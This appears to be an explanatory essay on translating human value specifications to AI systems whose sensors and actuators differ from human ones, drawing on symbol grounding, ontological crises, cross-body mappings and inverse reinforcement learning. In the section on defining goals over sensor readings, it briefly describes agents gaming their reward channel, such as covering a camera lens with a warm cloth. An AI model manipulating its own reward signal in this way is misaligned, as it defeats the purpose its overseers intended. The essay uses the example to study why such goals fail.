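# Specifying human values to systems with different sensors and actuators

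## The question and the terms it needs

A value specification is anything that conveys to an artificial system what people care about, such as a mathematical function, a reward the system learned from data, a set of preferences or a rule in plain English. The people who write one rely on concepts such as comfort, harm and consent, which humans formed using their eyes, skin and hands. The system that has to follow the specification, such as a warehouse robot or an underwater drone, may have sensors and motors that are nothing like these. How much of the specification keeps its meaning for such a system is an open question. Work on it comes from AI alignment (the field that studies how to make AI systems pursue what people intend), robotics, cognitive science and the philosophy of mind. Whether a system with the right specification would act on it is a separate problem.

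### A robot in a sickroom

One example is an imaginary care robot with one gripper, force sensors in its joints, and a thermal camera that records the surface temperature of whatever is in front of it. It has no skin, nose or tongue. A nurse leaves it with a bedridden patient for the night and gives it one instruction: keep the patient comfortable.

The robot's body limits what it can perceive. A human carer can feel a damp sheet under the blanket and smell an infected wound. The robot can't detect the smell. It may well detect the damp, because evaporation cools the sheet and the thermal camera would record a cold patch, so a missing sense doesn't always mean missing information. Fever is harder to interpret, because a patient whose fever is rising can shiver and feel cold while the thermal image shows a warm forehead. A robot that went by the image would take the blanket away.

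The robot's body also limits what it can do. Turning a person in bed to take pressure off a hip needs two arms or a good deal of body weight. With one gripper, the robot can pull at a blanket, shift a pillow or press the call button. If its instructions include "turn the patient every two hours", it has to work out what the turning is for before it can find a substitute. The robot may also have abilities that its instructions don't anticipate. Its gripper doesn't tire, so it could hold a patient's leg in one position for six hours, which no one thought to forbid because no nurse would do it.

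The robot's concepts may also differ from a nurse's. If it sorts the sensor records of many nights into kinds, those kinds will follow differences that its sensors register and its gripper can bring about, such as warm and still, warm and moving, or heavy on the left side. They might not match what a nurse means by comfort, which depends on pain, thirst, embarrassment and the itch under a plaster cast. Better hardware alone would not solve this, because a robot with a sharp camera and a strong arm could still use categories that nobody had in mind.

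### Agents, rewards and world models

An *agent* is anything that perceives its surroundings and acts on them, so the nurse and the robot are both agents. An agent perceives through its *sensors* and acts through its *actuators*. Its *embodiment* consists of these parts and the physical limits they impose. A *state* is how things stand at one moment, for example that the blanket is on, the patient is asleep and the room is at 19 °C. An agent can rarely observe the state directly, so it estimates the state from sensor readings. It expresses that estimate in terms of its *world model* (or ontology), the set of states, objects and variables it uses to describe its environment. The robot's world model might contain a variable for the temperature at each pixel but none for nausea. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state.

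A *utility function* assigns a number to each state or history according to how good it is. A *reward function* scores each state or step, and the agent tries to maximise the sum over time. Designers usually discount later rewards, which gives the quantity

G = R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + … = Σ γᵗR(sₜ), summed over t = 0, 1, 2, …

where sₜ is the state at time t, R is the reward function and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, one unit of reward ten steps away counts for 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, now. Since actions have uncertain results, the agent looks for the policy with the highest expected value of G.

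Embodiment affects this formula in two places. First, R takes a state as its input, so someone has to choose which variables a state contains, and a function written over one agent's variables is undefined over another's until someone translates it. Second, the sequence s₀, s₁, s₂ … depends on the *transition dynamics*, the probabilities with which actions lead from one state to the next. These differ between a person with two arms and a machine with one gripper, so a nurse and a robot with the same R could have different best policies.

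The essay *What is ambitious value learning?* says that the choice between reward and utility makes no material difference as long as the function can depend on history. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error from a reward signal, rewards typically depend only on states. That may be enough for comfort, but it isn't enough for consent. A patient can lie washed under a fresh sheet whether she agreed to the washing or refused it, and a function of the present scene alone gives both cases the same number.

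### Three routes to a specification

*What is ambitious value learning?* describes the specification problem as defining the behaviour people would want from an AI system. Computing that behaviour is a separate task, so one can assume unlimited computing power when defining it. People commonly try to define it in three ways.

Designers can write the function by hand. For the care robot, they might award a point for every minute the patient's skin temperature stays within a set range and subtract ten for every push above a certain force. The essay gives a pessimistic view of hand-writing in general, because even small errors in a specification can lead to bad results. A different body causes problems for this method when a variable in the formula has no counterpart in the system's sensors, or when the nearest sensor reading measures something else.

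Alternatively, the system can learn values from human behaviour or feedback. The main technique is inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the reward function that best explains observed behaviour. Much of that work aims at imitation, which can at best match human performance. The more ambitious version aims at a utility function that captures what humans care about, so that a more capable system could do better for them than they do for themselves. A system with a different body can learn the wrong values if it mistakes a limit of the human body for a preference. For example, a nurse might switch on a lamp in order to see, and a robot might infer that patients like lamps.

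The remaining route uses rules in words. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) uses "constitution" to mean rules of safe behaviour, written in natural language, that form a preamble in an AI model's prompt. This route is appealing because words can cover common-sense constraints that nobody could list in full. The paper's examples include keeping a soft toy off a hot stove, keeping peanuts away from a person with a nut allergy, and carrying a wine glass upright. A different body causes problems for this route when a word such as "hot" or "gently" takes its meaning from human sensation and the robot has to match it to one of its own sensor readings.

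### The symbol grounding problem

How words come to refer to things is an older puzzle. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, Harnad (1990) asked how the symbols in a formal system could have a meaning of their own, beyond the one human readers project onto them. He was criticizing the theory that thinking is the manipulation of symbols by rules that depend only on the symbols' shapes. He compared such a system to someone trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese/Chinese dictionary, where each entry leads only to more Chinese characters. Someone who already speaks another language might eventually succeed, as cryptologists do with ancient scripts, by drawing on their first language and their experience of the world. But no one could learn a first language this way, and Harnad added in a footnote that the whole of Chinese literature would be no more help than the dictionary.

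Harnad's proposed solution builds meaning up from the senses. An agent first has *iconic representations*, which are analogue copies of what objects project onto its sensory surfaces, such as the many shapes that horses cast on a retina. These let it judge how alike two inputs are, but they aren't enough to identify a horse, because there are too many icons and they shade into one another. For that it needs *categorical representations*, which keep only the features that reliably separate horses from things one might confuse with them. It learns most of these from experience, and Harnad thought neural networks were a natural candidate for how. The name of such a category is an elementary symbol, and further symbols can inherit its grounding. If "horse" and "stripes" are both grounded, then "zebra" can mean "horse with stripes", and someone who has never seen a zebra could recognise one.

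The example changes if the care robot's thermal camera replaces the retina. The robot can probably still recognize a horse as a large warm body with a characteristic outline. But at night, when black hair and white hair have much the same temperature, stripes don't show up in a thermal image, so the definition of "zebra" is useless to the robot even though every word in it is well grounded for a person. Grounding therefore doesn't guarantee *shared* grounding, which Harnad's paper does not address. He also set motor skills aside, assuming that his account of the senses would carry over to movement, but a word like "gently" depends on movement.

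Two limits on the argument matter for values. First, Harnad held that grounding is, strictly speaking, a problem for models of the mind and not for AI in general. If an automated dictionary works, its symbols don't need to mean anything to it. The robot may not need inner meanings either, but it performs well only if its category "comfortable" picks out the comfortable patients. Second, as *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) points out, Harnad directed the argument only at symbolic AI. He counted it an advantage of neural networks that they escape the problem as long as they are not proposed as symbol systems. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) nonetheless applies the constraint to systems whose internal representations are linked by statistical association, stating that without a connection to referents in the world, such a system does not represent what its symbols mean. Harnad's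 footnote about Chinese literature already suggests this.

### Umwelt

Half a century before Harnad, the biologist Jakob von Uexküll wrote *A Foray into the Worlds of Animals and Humans* (1934), which describes for general readers how the world appears to a particular organism through its senses and actions. Everything an animal perceives makes up its perception world, and everything it does makes up its effect world. Together they form one closed unit, the *Umwelt* (German for "environment").

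Von Uexkull's best-known case is the tick, whose full life story appears in *A Stroll Through the Worlds of Animals and Men*, an older English translation of the same book. The tick has no eyes and is deaf, but her skin senses light, which guides her to the tip of a twig, where she waits. She lets go when she smells butyric acid, which the skin glands of all mammals give off. If she lands on something cold, she climbs back up. When the surface is warm, she searches for a hairless spot, bores in and drinks. Experimenters offered ticks other fluids behind artificial membranes, and the ticks drank any that were the right temperature.

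In a wood, butyric acid and warmth together reliably indicate a mammal, and a warm fluid under the skin is blood. In the laboratory, these signs were present without the mammal or the blood. A robot that treats a certain range of skin temperatures as comfort has the same problem as the tick. Its measure works as long as warm patients are mostly comfortable, but fails for a patient who lies in pain under a heated blanket.

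Von Uexküll applied the idea of an Umwelt to people too. He wrote that an animal's Umwelt is a piece cut out of its surroundings, and that those surroundings are simply our own human Umwelt. Even one person's senses don't give a consistent picture of space, since a cup looks larger as it nears the mouth but feels the same size in the hand. An engineer who lists everything the care robot fails to perceive is working from a human point of view, and may leave out what the robot perceives and people don't.

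He would have objected to saying that a robot has an Umwelt. He regarded a camera as a perception tool and a gripper as an effect tool, both aids to a living subject, and he had no patience with colleagues who thought animals were machines. More recent authors don't restrict the term to living subjects. In *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis*, Bosch, Sommers and colleagues (2026) hold that an artificial neural network also has an Umwelt, determined by its architecture, training data and learning objective. In this weaker sense, which makes no claim about experience, the care robot has an Umwelt too.

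### One world or many

Some researchers expect the differences between such worlds to fade as systems improve. They reason that there is only one reality, with a definite structure, and that any system that predicts it well must eventually capture that structure. The best-known version of this view is the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026), which rejects that hypothesis, quotes its central claim that neural networks with different objectives, data and modalities "are converging to a shared statistical model of reality". Such convergence would be a simple explanation for why systems that learned separately have similar internal representations. For instance, humans, mice and various computer models all have detectors for oriented edges, because these are the optimal way to break down natural images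 with limited energy. If these researchers are right, a capable enough care robot would form something close to the human concept of comfort unprompted, and the nurse would only have to point to it.

*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) offers a more modest reading, in which models may converge toward a shared statistical model of the structure that generates their observations. That shared model would still cover a lot, but there is less reason to expect it to cover embarrassment or an itch that leaves no trace in heat or force.

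Others expect bodies to have a lasting effect on concepts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Embodied Cognition* calls this thesis Conceptualization and attributes an influential defence of it to the linguist George Lakoff and the philosopher Mark Johnson. They argued that people understand unfamiliar ideas through metaphors, that these metaphors must ultimately rest on basic concepts, and that basic concepts such as *up* come from moving an upright human body. If so, the body also shapes abstract thought, and spherical beings could not develop some human concepts. The encyclopedia calls this last claim entirely speculative, since there are no spherical beings to test.

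Bosch and colleagues reach a similar expectation from ecology. In their view, a system's representations are a compromise among many constraints, including its sensors, means of action, goals and energy supply, so two systems share representations only where their constraints overlap. Bees see ultraviolet but not red, and they lean towards the view that more brain capacity and more data would not give a bee human representations. This prediction has not been tested.

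Critics of the embodied view distinguish a concept from a conception. The concept *bachelor* means an unmarried man, while a person's conception of bachelors may include youth and late nights. Similarly, how a hand grips a pan may be part of someone's conception of pans without being part of what "pan" means. If this distinction holds for comfort, the robot and the nurse could have the same concept but recognise comfort by quite different signs. The specification would then need no change, and the problem would be how to measure comfort. If the distinction fails, the robot would be measuring something other than what the nurse means by comfort, even if its measurements were perfect.

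The two camps disagree less than their slogans suggest. Bosch and colleagues grant that some basic features are probably common to all animals. Echolocation, sight, touch and whiskers supply very different information, yet any of them can reveal a solid object in the way. Both sides would therefore expect the care robot to share the nurse's concept of a bed rail. They disagree about how many less basic concepts the robot and nurse would share, and most of what people want to put into a value specification involves those concepts.

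## Translating a goal from one world model to another

Designers can only write a utility function over a world model they understand. If the agent later plans with a different model, the function has to be translated. Peter de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) proposes a way to compute the translation. He uses "ontological crisis" for the moment when an agent replaces its model and finds that its goal is no longer well defined. In one of his examples, an agent that uses a classical physics model has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which its designers defined in terms of the movement of atoms. If the agent switches to a quantum model, that model may not refer to atoms, and the agent can't evaluate its plans until its goal is translated.

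De Blanc considered a single agent that improves its model. A nurse and a care robot are two agents with different bodies, but the formal problem starts the same way, with an old model O₀ that has a utility function and a new model O₁ that lacks one.

### Finite state models

De Blanc restricts his method to *finite state models*, which have a finite number of hidden states that the agent does not observe directly. At each time step, the agent sends out a *motor symbol*. The previous state and the motor symbol determine the probabilities for the model's next state, and that state determines the probabilities for the *sensor symbol* it produces. The motor alphabet and sensor alphabet are the full sets of motor symbols and sensor symbols, respectively.

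A model with n states consists of one n × n transition matrix Tˣ for each motor symbol x, plus one output matrix A. Column j of Tˣ contains the probabilities of the next state when the agent does x in state j. Column j of A contains the probabilities of each sensor reading in state j.

De Blanc's worked example is a corridor. The agent believes that it has four cells in a row. It can step left or right, and it stays where it is if it walks into an end wall. It can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or at neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. In matrix form, the old model is:

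```
T₀ᴸ =  1 1 0 0      T₀ᴿ =  0 0 0 0      A₀ =  1 0 0 0
       0 0 1 0             1 0 0 0            0 1 1 0
       0 0 0 1             0 1 0 0            0 0 0 1
       0 0 0 0             0 0 1 1
```

The second column of T₀ᴸ has its 1 in the top row because a step left from cell 2 leads to cell 1. The two middle columns of A₀ are identical because the agent can't see any difference between cells 2 and 3. The agent's utility function is U = (0, 0, 0, 1).

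Then the agent discovers that the corridor has five cells. The new matrices follow the same pattern with one more row and column, but U has only four entries. De Blanc thinks the most plausible answer is that the agent should stand at the right end of the longer corridor. He finds the cell next to it barely acceptable and any other answer counterintuitive.

### The map and how to score it

The translation uses a map φ that gives, for each state in the new model, a probability distribution over states in the old one. In the corridor, φ is a matrix with four rows and five columns. The translated utility function is U∘φ, so the utility of a new state is the average utility of the old states it corresponds to, weighted by these probabilities. The map runs from new to old because the original utilities are defined on the old states.

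De Blanc wants φ to depend only on the structure of the two models, not on how anyone labels the states. If the models are identical in structure, φ should match them up exactly, and if they are nearly identical, nearly exactly. He expects the models to be similar because both describe the same reality.

To measure this, he introduces a second map, φ⁻¹, from the old model to the new one, though it need not be a true inverse. He then borrows the idea of *bisimulation* from computer science, where two systems bisimulate each other if either can stand in for the other. To predict what action x will do in the new model, the agent can translate its current state into the old model with φ, apply T₀ˣ there, and translate the result back with φ⁻¹. The outcome should be close to the result of applying T₁ˣ directly. The same should hold in the opposite direction, and both models should predict similar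 sensor readings.

He measures closeness with the Kullback-Leibler divergence. For a true distribution p and an approximation q, this is D(p‖q) = Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ). It is zero if the two are the same and infinite if q rules out something that can happen under p. For matrices, he adds up the divergences of the columns. The method then searches for the φ and φ⁻¹ that minimise

Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹).

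The formula printed in the paper differs from the version above in the two sensor terms. It has φ⁻¹A₀φ where that version has A₀φ. The product φ⁻¹A₀φ is undefined in the corridor example because A₀φ has three rows (one per sensor symbol) and φ⁻¹ has four columns. According to the paper's text, A₀φ should be close to A₁ and A₁φ⁻¹ should be close to A₀, and both of these products are defined.

### The corridor result

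De Blanc ran a simple hill-climbing program, which starts from random values and keeps making small improvements. It got stuck in several local optima. The best result of ten runs was:

```
φ =  1  0  0      0  0       φ⁻¹ =  1  0.014  0.001  0
     0  1  0.503  0  0              0  0.715  0      0
     0  0  0.496  1  0              0  0.270  0.283  0
     0  0  0      0  1              0  0      0.715  0
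                                    0  0      0      1
```

The new end cells correspond to the old end cells, and the new middle cell is split about evenly between old cells 2 and 3. The bottom row of φ gives the translated goal, U∘φ = (0, 0, 0, 0, 1), so the agent goes to the right end.

The map is less accurate in the middle. A step right from new cell 3 actually leads to cell 4, but if the agent predicts the result by going through the old model, it gives cell 4 a probability of only 0.36, against 0.50 for cell 5 and 0.14 for staying in cell 3. This doesn't harm a goal about the end cells. But if the goal had been to stand on old cell 2, the translation would give new cell 2 a utility of 1 and new cell 3 a utility of 0.503, and it isn't obvious that someone with that goal would value new cell 3 about half as much as new cell 2.

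De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it is computationally intractable for large models. He imagines that in practice, before switching the agent on, programmers would write the utility function for one model they understand and have it translated to every other model the agent might adopt.

### When the symbols are not shared

De Blanc assumes that the agent's embodiment fixes both alphabets. He does not consider models with different alphabets, and he leaves replaced sensors or motors to anyone who wants to extend the method. That is a large omission for the care robot. Since the method ignores the labels on the states, the symbols are the only labels the two models share. For example, "left" in T₀ᴸ and "left" in T₁ᴸ are the same command to the same motor.

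The corridor example shows how much this matters. The following derivation is not in de Blanc's paper. Let J be the 4 × 4 matrix that reverses the order of the old cells. The corridor is its own mirror image, so JT₀ᴸJ = T₀ᴿ, and reversing the columns of A₀ has the same effect as swapping the readings "left end" and "right end". The mirror image of the map φ is φ′ = Jφ, which matches new cell 5 to old cell 1. As long as the symbols are shared, the divergence for φ′ is infinite, because in new cell 1 the agent sees "left end" but φ′ predicts "right end" with certainty.

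Suppose instead that the new model belongs to a different body. Its motors take the commands *a* and *b*, its sensors return *p*, *q* or *r*, and there is no record of which command moves it which way. The translation now has to match symbols as well as states. The intended matching pairs *a* with left and *b* with right, *p* with the left end and *r* with the right end. The swapped matching pairs *a* with right, *b* with left, *p* with the right end and *r* with the left end. If φ′ goes with the swapped matching, the term for command *a* compares T₁ᵃ with

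φ′⁻¹T₀ᴿφ′ = φ⁻¹JT₀ᴿJφ = φ⁻¹T₀ᴸφ,

where φ′⁻¹ = φ⁻¹J. This is exactly what the intended matching compares it with. The reversals cancel in the other terms too, so both translations get the same score. But they give different goals:

U∘φ = (0, 0, 0, 0, 1) and U∘φ′ = (1, 0, 0, 0, 0).

The goal "Stand at the right end" translates equally well as "Stand at the right end" or "Stand at the left end." Averaging the two translations would give each end a utility of ½, and the agent would presumably walk to whichever was nearer. It couldn't find out which translation was correct by exploring, because any record of its moves and readings fits both.

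This matters only for goals that treat the two ends differently. "Stand at either end" means the same thing under both maps. In the sickroom, however, a patient with a pressure sore needs the robot to keep her off her *left* hip, and most of what a thermal camera or force sensor would register is nearly the same on both sides of the human body.

One event that both agents can identify, such as a bell that rings at the right end, is enough to break the tie. If the new body reads *r* when the bell rings beside it, then *r* means the right end and *b* is the command that leads there. A bell in the middle cell would not help. The bell would be unnecessary if the corridor were asymmetric and the new body's sensors could detect the difference. For example, if the cell next to the right wall gave a unique reading, only one matching would put that reading in the correct place.

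### Why not define goals on sensor readings?

Designers could try to avoid translation by defining the goal over percepts, the agent's sensor readings. De Blanc accepts that this gets around an ontological crisis, because the set of possible percept sequences stays the same whatever the agent believes about the world. For example, AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent with unlimited computing power, always maximises the values that arrive in its reward channel.

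De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because the people who build agents care about what happens in the environment. A reward signal is only a proxy for what happens there, and the agent may try to manipulate the system that produces it. *Ontology identification problem*, an article on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, gives a similar example. An AIXI with the goal of seeing pictures of diamonds would arrange for something to take over its webcam and show it those pictures. A care robot with the goal of seeing a warm, even thermal image could achieve it by hanging a warm cloth over the lens.

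Changing the system's body creates a more basic difficulty. A goal defined over percepts still works after a change of model only because the set of possible sensor readings stays fixed, and de Blanc's own method needs the same assumption. A goal defined over the sensations in a nurse's fingertips, for example, is undefined for a thermal camera.

### The diamond maximiser

De Blanc compares two models that are written out in full. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky posed a harder version of the problem in *Diamond maximizer* (2015), which asks how to specify an agent that would make as much diamond as possible, given vast computing power. He chose diamond because its amount can be defined precisely, as the number of carbon atoms with covalent bonds to four other carbon atoms, so there is no need to argue about values as there would be with comfort.

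The Arbital article identifies two remaining obstacles. One is the *unknown substrate*. The designers may not know what the world is ultimately made of, and a definition of diamond in terms of protons may fail if protons turn out to consist of something else. The other is the *unknown representation*. Even if the designers know exactly what diamond is, they may not know where to find it in the agent's model. AIXI considers every program that could generate its sensor data. One of these programs might simulate the world down to the last atom, but there is no general rule for counting the diamonds in it.

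The obvious remedy of allowing only models that the designers can read can fail if those models can't represent the real world directly. The article imagines an agent, AIXI-atomic, that considers only universes made of classical atoms, so that a function which counts carbon bonds can run on all of them. When this agent sees the results of quantum experiments, it can't represent a quantum world directly, so the simplest explanation left to it is a classical universe containing a gigantic computer, made of atoms, that simulates quantum physics and feeds the results to the agent's webcam. The agent would then try to make diamonds in the universe outside the simulation, and it is unclear what it would do.

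A sensible agent would decide that a carbon atom had always been a nucleus with six protons, and would keep making diamonds. The article calls this *utility rebinding* and says there are no candidate formulas for it. That seems slightly too strong, since de Blanc's criterion is a candidate for small finite models, though that criterion doesn't help with a model whose states nobody can list. According to the article, the problem should also arise well before an AI discovers any new physics, because a system may find a more efficient way to represent diamonds before it learns what they are made of.

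Its suggested solutions depend on the agent's body to different degrees. Designers could describe the structure of diamond and have a program search the agent's model for anything that fits, such as a unit with tetrahedral bonds to four similar units. The description doesn't refer to any sensor, and a mirror-image diamond is still a diamond, so the ambiguity in the corridor wouldn't matter. This approach assumes that the model contains a recognisable category for diamond, and researchers studying natural latents are looking for conditions that would guarantee one. Alternatively, the agent could treat diamond as whatever causes a set of labelled pictures. This ties the goal to a camera, so a body with different sensors would need its own labelled data. The agent could also ask its programmers whenever it was unsure, but it would then have to locate the programmers in its new model.

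Even a good translation can involve a choice about values. Once the diamond maximiser knows about neutrons, it has to decide whether carbon-14, which forms the same bonds but is heavier, counts as carbon. Similarly, if the robot's model has separate variables for pain, muscle tension and wakefulness, any translation of the nurse's term "comfortable" has to specify whether it applies to a heavily sedated patient, a question the nurse may never have had to answer.

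A commenter on the article objects that the problem is an artifact of the example. Diamond is so easy to define that people are tempted to write the agent's model by hand, which everyone agrees is a dead end for real values. A system that learned what "programmer" means from its perceptions could repeat the learning process after its theory of physics changed. This is a fair reply when only the theory changes. When the sensors also change, the learning process starts from different data and may not arrive at the same concept.

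### Maps between different bodies

Researchers in reinforcement learning and robotics have studied pairs of agents with different states and actions. They usually describe each agent as a *Markov decision process* (MDP), which consists of states, actions, transition probabilities and a reward function. An MDP is simpler than de Blanc's models because the agent sees the state directly.

The oldest tool for translating a goal between world models is the MDP homomorphism, which *Policy Gradient Methods in the Presence of Symmetries and State Abstractions* (2023) traces to Ravindran and Barto in 2001. It uses a map f from the states of a detailed process to those of a simpler one, and an action map gₛ for each state s. The action map depends on the state because an action like "forward" means "right" to a robot facing right and "left" to one facing left. Matched state-action pairs must have equal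 rewards, and the probability of reaching f(s′) in the simple process must equal the total probability of reaching any state that f maps there in the detailed one. If both conditions hold, an optimal policy for the simple process can be converted into an optimal policy for the detailed one.

*Compositional Behavioral Semantics for State Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates merging states, with actions and observations fixed, from adapting one set of actions to another. A homomorphism does both at once. Translating a goal to a new body requires both, but de Blanc's φ only merges states.

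Exact homomorphisms are rare, however. There isn't one from the five-cell corridor to the four-cell corridor. If new cell 1 matches old cell 1 and steps right match steps right, then new cells 4 and 5 both have to match old cell 4. But a step left from new cell 5 leads to new cell 4, while a step left from old cell 4 leads to old cell 3. *Continuous MDP Homomorphisms and Homomorphic Policy Gradient* (2022) notes that exact homomorphisms are sensitive to small changes in rewards or transitions. Approximate versions of the conditions are meant to reduce this sensitivity. The reward condition is also awkward for translating goals, because it assumes the new body already has a reward function. Without that condition, a corridor's mirror image also counts as a match.

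In *Domain Adaptive Imitation Learning*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2019) replace the known reward with demonstrations. They learn a state map and an action map from recordings of both bodies doing the same set of tasks, and nobody has to pair up individual moments. Each extra task tends to reduce the number of maps that fit all the tasks. In the corridor, demonstrations of both bodies walking to the right end would rule out the mirror map. In a test that matched a pendulum to a pole balanced on a moving cart, their program correctly ignored the cart, with a mean error of 0.178 against 1.62 for the best competing method. They also state that no map exists if a task needs a freedom of movement that only the human has, because the robot has no matching states. A one-gripper robot therefore can't imitate a nurse who demonstrates how to turn a patient.

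*Learning Cross-Domain Correspondence for Control with Dynamics Cycle-Consistency* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) uses random movements from both bodies instead of shared tasks in most of its experiments. An older technique, cycle-consistency, checks that something translated into the other domain and back comes out unchanged. This is too weak, because a map that sends every moment to the next one passes if the return map reverses the shift. Zhang and colleagues therefore require that translating a state and an action, then carrying out the translated action in the other body, gives the same result as translating the first body's next state. De Blanc's bisimulation criterion requires much the same thing.

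They used the maps to run a policy trained on a simulated two-legged "cheetah" in a three-legged one. The policy scored 2,471 there, compared with 6,270 in its original body and −43 with a map learned by ordinary cycle-consistency. For these bodies, they initialised the action map by matching the joints that both bodies had and having the extra leg copy its neighbour, which amounts to a partial dictionary of motor symbols. In another experiment, they matched camera images of a real robot arm to the states of a simulated one. The sensors differed completely, but the actions were the same.

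The corridor's ambiguity also arises in this work. In *Weakly Supervised Correspondence Learning*, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2022) point out that if each body has two recorded trajectories, a map that swaps them can satisfy Zhang and colleagues' requirement with zero error. They therefore give the program similarity labels for some pairs of states, based on a simple property such as location. With 1,000 labelled pairs and the consistency requirement extended over five steps, the cheetah scored 1,455, compared with 1,251 with the five-step requirement alone. The labels were based on position along the x-axis, the direction in which the robot was supposed to run, so in effect they removed the ambiguity about direction.

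*Cross-Domain Imitation Learning via Optimal Transport* (Fickinger, Cohen and colleagues, 2021) presents a method that needs only one expert demonstration and a way to measure distances within each body's states and actions. The method rewards the new agent when the distances between points on its path resemble those on the expert's path. Reflections leave distances unchanged, so even under ideal conditions the method may find a mirror image of the best policy, or a similar transformation of it, instead of the best policy itself. The paper reports that repeated runs with different random seeds could find an optimal policy, but someone still has to identify which run found it.

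Other methods need different kinds of recordings. *Cross-domain Imitation from Observations* (2021) uses demonstrations that show states but not the expert's actions. *Frame-Level Temporal Alignment for Human-to-Robot Visual Adaptation* (2026) still uses paired videos of a human and a robot, but doesn't need labels showing which frames match.

| Method | What it produces | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
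| de Blanc | State map | Both models in full, with the same motor and sensor symbols |
| MDP homomorphism | State and action maps | Both processes in full, including rewards |
| Kim and colleagues | State and action maps | Demonstrations of the same tasks in both bodies |
| Zhang and colleagues | Observation and action maps | Unpaired movements of both bodies; a rough matching of joints if the bodies differ in shape |
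| Wang and colleagues | State and action maps | Unpaired movements of both bodies; similarity labels for some pairs |
| Fickinger and colleagues | Policy for the new body | One expert demonstration; a distance measure for each body |

A state map from any of these methods could translate a utility function as de Blanc's φ does. But the experiments tested running, swimming and reaching, and the researchers could tell a good map from a bad one because they already had a score for the new body, such as how far the cheetah ran. A care robot has no such score for comfort, because the translation is supposed to provide it. The nurse would have to discover a bad map some other way, perhaps from the patient's complaints.

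## Inferring values from the behaviour of a different body

If nobody can write down a score for comfort, the care robot might work one out by watching the nurse. She lowers the bed, turns the pillow and draws the curtain. These actions presumably reflect what her patients need, but they also reflect her own body, which has two hands, arms that tire and a back she can injure.

### Which action counts as the same?

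The simplest way for a robot to learn from the nurse would be to copy her, but it would have to work out which of its own actions correspond to hers. Roboticists call this the *correspondence problem*. *The Correspondence Problem* (Dautenhahn and Nehaniv, 2002) notes that the matching looks obvious when two bodies are similar, because a left arm corresponds to a left arm and picking up a fruit corresponds to picking up the same type of fruit. It is less obvious for a robot with one gripper, which has no left arm. *Like Me?* (Nehaniv and Dautenhahn, 2001) argues that an imitator should use whatever its own body allows to bring about corresponding effects. Whether the robot has succeeded then depends on how someone chooses to measure the difference between its behaviour and the nurse's.

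In *Imitation With ALICE*, Alissandrakis, Nehaniv and Dautenhahn (2002) studied imitation between different bodies using chess pieces, whose movement rules stand in for the bodies. When a Queen moves three squares east, a Rook can make the same move and a King can take three single steps. A Bishop can't reach the target, which is on a square of the other colour, so it stops next to it. A Knight can get there in three moves, but one of them takes it further from the target, and a simple program that accepts only moves towards the target leaves the Knight on a neighbouring square. Their ALICE program searches the imitator's past moves for such detours and stores them in a library of corresponding actions.

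The imitator could also try to match every square the Queen crossed, or only the square where she ended up, and these goals give different paths. The choice matters in Alissandrakis and colleagues' example of a robot that watches a house painter. The robot could copy each brush stroke or throw a bucket of paint at the wall. Throwing the bucket might do well if success is measured by how evenly the paint covers the wall, and it counts as a failure only if the measure also includes the windows and the carpet. One already has to know what the painter cares about to choose a good measure.

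Some methods avoid the problem. *DIRIGENt* (2025) describes one that alters a human demonstration to look like a robot's. *Metric-Based Imitation Learning Between Two Dissimilar Anthropomorphic Robotic Arms* (Ebner von Eschenbach, Manela and colleagues, 2020) mentions two more, in which a person guides the robot's arm by hand or operates it remotely. The paper's own method uses a measure of distance between the two arms. All of these can help a robot reproduce a movement, but the robot doesn't learn from them what the movement was for.

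### How a reward explains behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) tries to recover the purpose of an expert's behaviour by inferring the reward behind it. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) repeats computer scientist Stuart Russell's argument that a reward transfers better than a policy, because a small change in the environment can make a policy useless while the goal stays the same.

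Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, write the inference with Bayes' rule:

P(R | ζ) = P(ζ | R) · P(R) / P(ζ)

Here ζ is a recorded sequence of states and actions, R is a candidate reward function, and P(R) is how plausible R was before the observation. The likelihood P(ζ | R) is the product of the probabilities of the individual actions:

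P(ζ | R) = Π π(aₜ | sₜ), multiplied over all steps t

The policy π is that of someone who usually picks the best action but sometimes doesn't, which makes the likelihood "noisy-optimal":

π(a | s) = exp(Q(s,a)/β) / Σ_b exp(Q(s,b)/β)

Q(s,a) is the value of taking action a in state s and continuing with the same policy. When the noise parameter β is small, the person nearly always takes the best action, and when it is large, they choose almost at random. The observer needs both the reward and the transition dynamics T to compute Q.

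Suppose the nurse has to keep a patient's leg raised overnight. She can hold it or put a pillow under it. The robot starts with two equally likely hypotheses. Either the pillow is worth 1 and holding is worth 0, or the reverse. With β = 0.5, the nurse chooses the better action with probability e²/(e² + 1), or about 0.88. After seeing her use a pillow on three nights, the robot gives the first hypothesis a probability of 0.998.

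But no nurse can hold up a leg all night. If the pillow is her only option, both hypotheses predict with certainty that she will use it, and the robot should still give each a probability of 0.5. The robot became confident because it computed Q with the dynamics of its own gripper, which doesn't tire.

The nurse's body can also affect R. She may fetch a hoist to protect her back even when she could lift a patient alone. This is a real preference, so a perfect learner would recover it, but it has nothing to do with the patient's comfort. A robot that adopted it would be guarding against an injury it can't suffer. Ignoring everything that looks like self-protection would be no safer. The nurse keeps her hand out of scalding water, and a robot that dismissed this as relevant only to her body would overlook that the water would burn the patient too.

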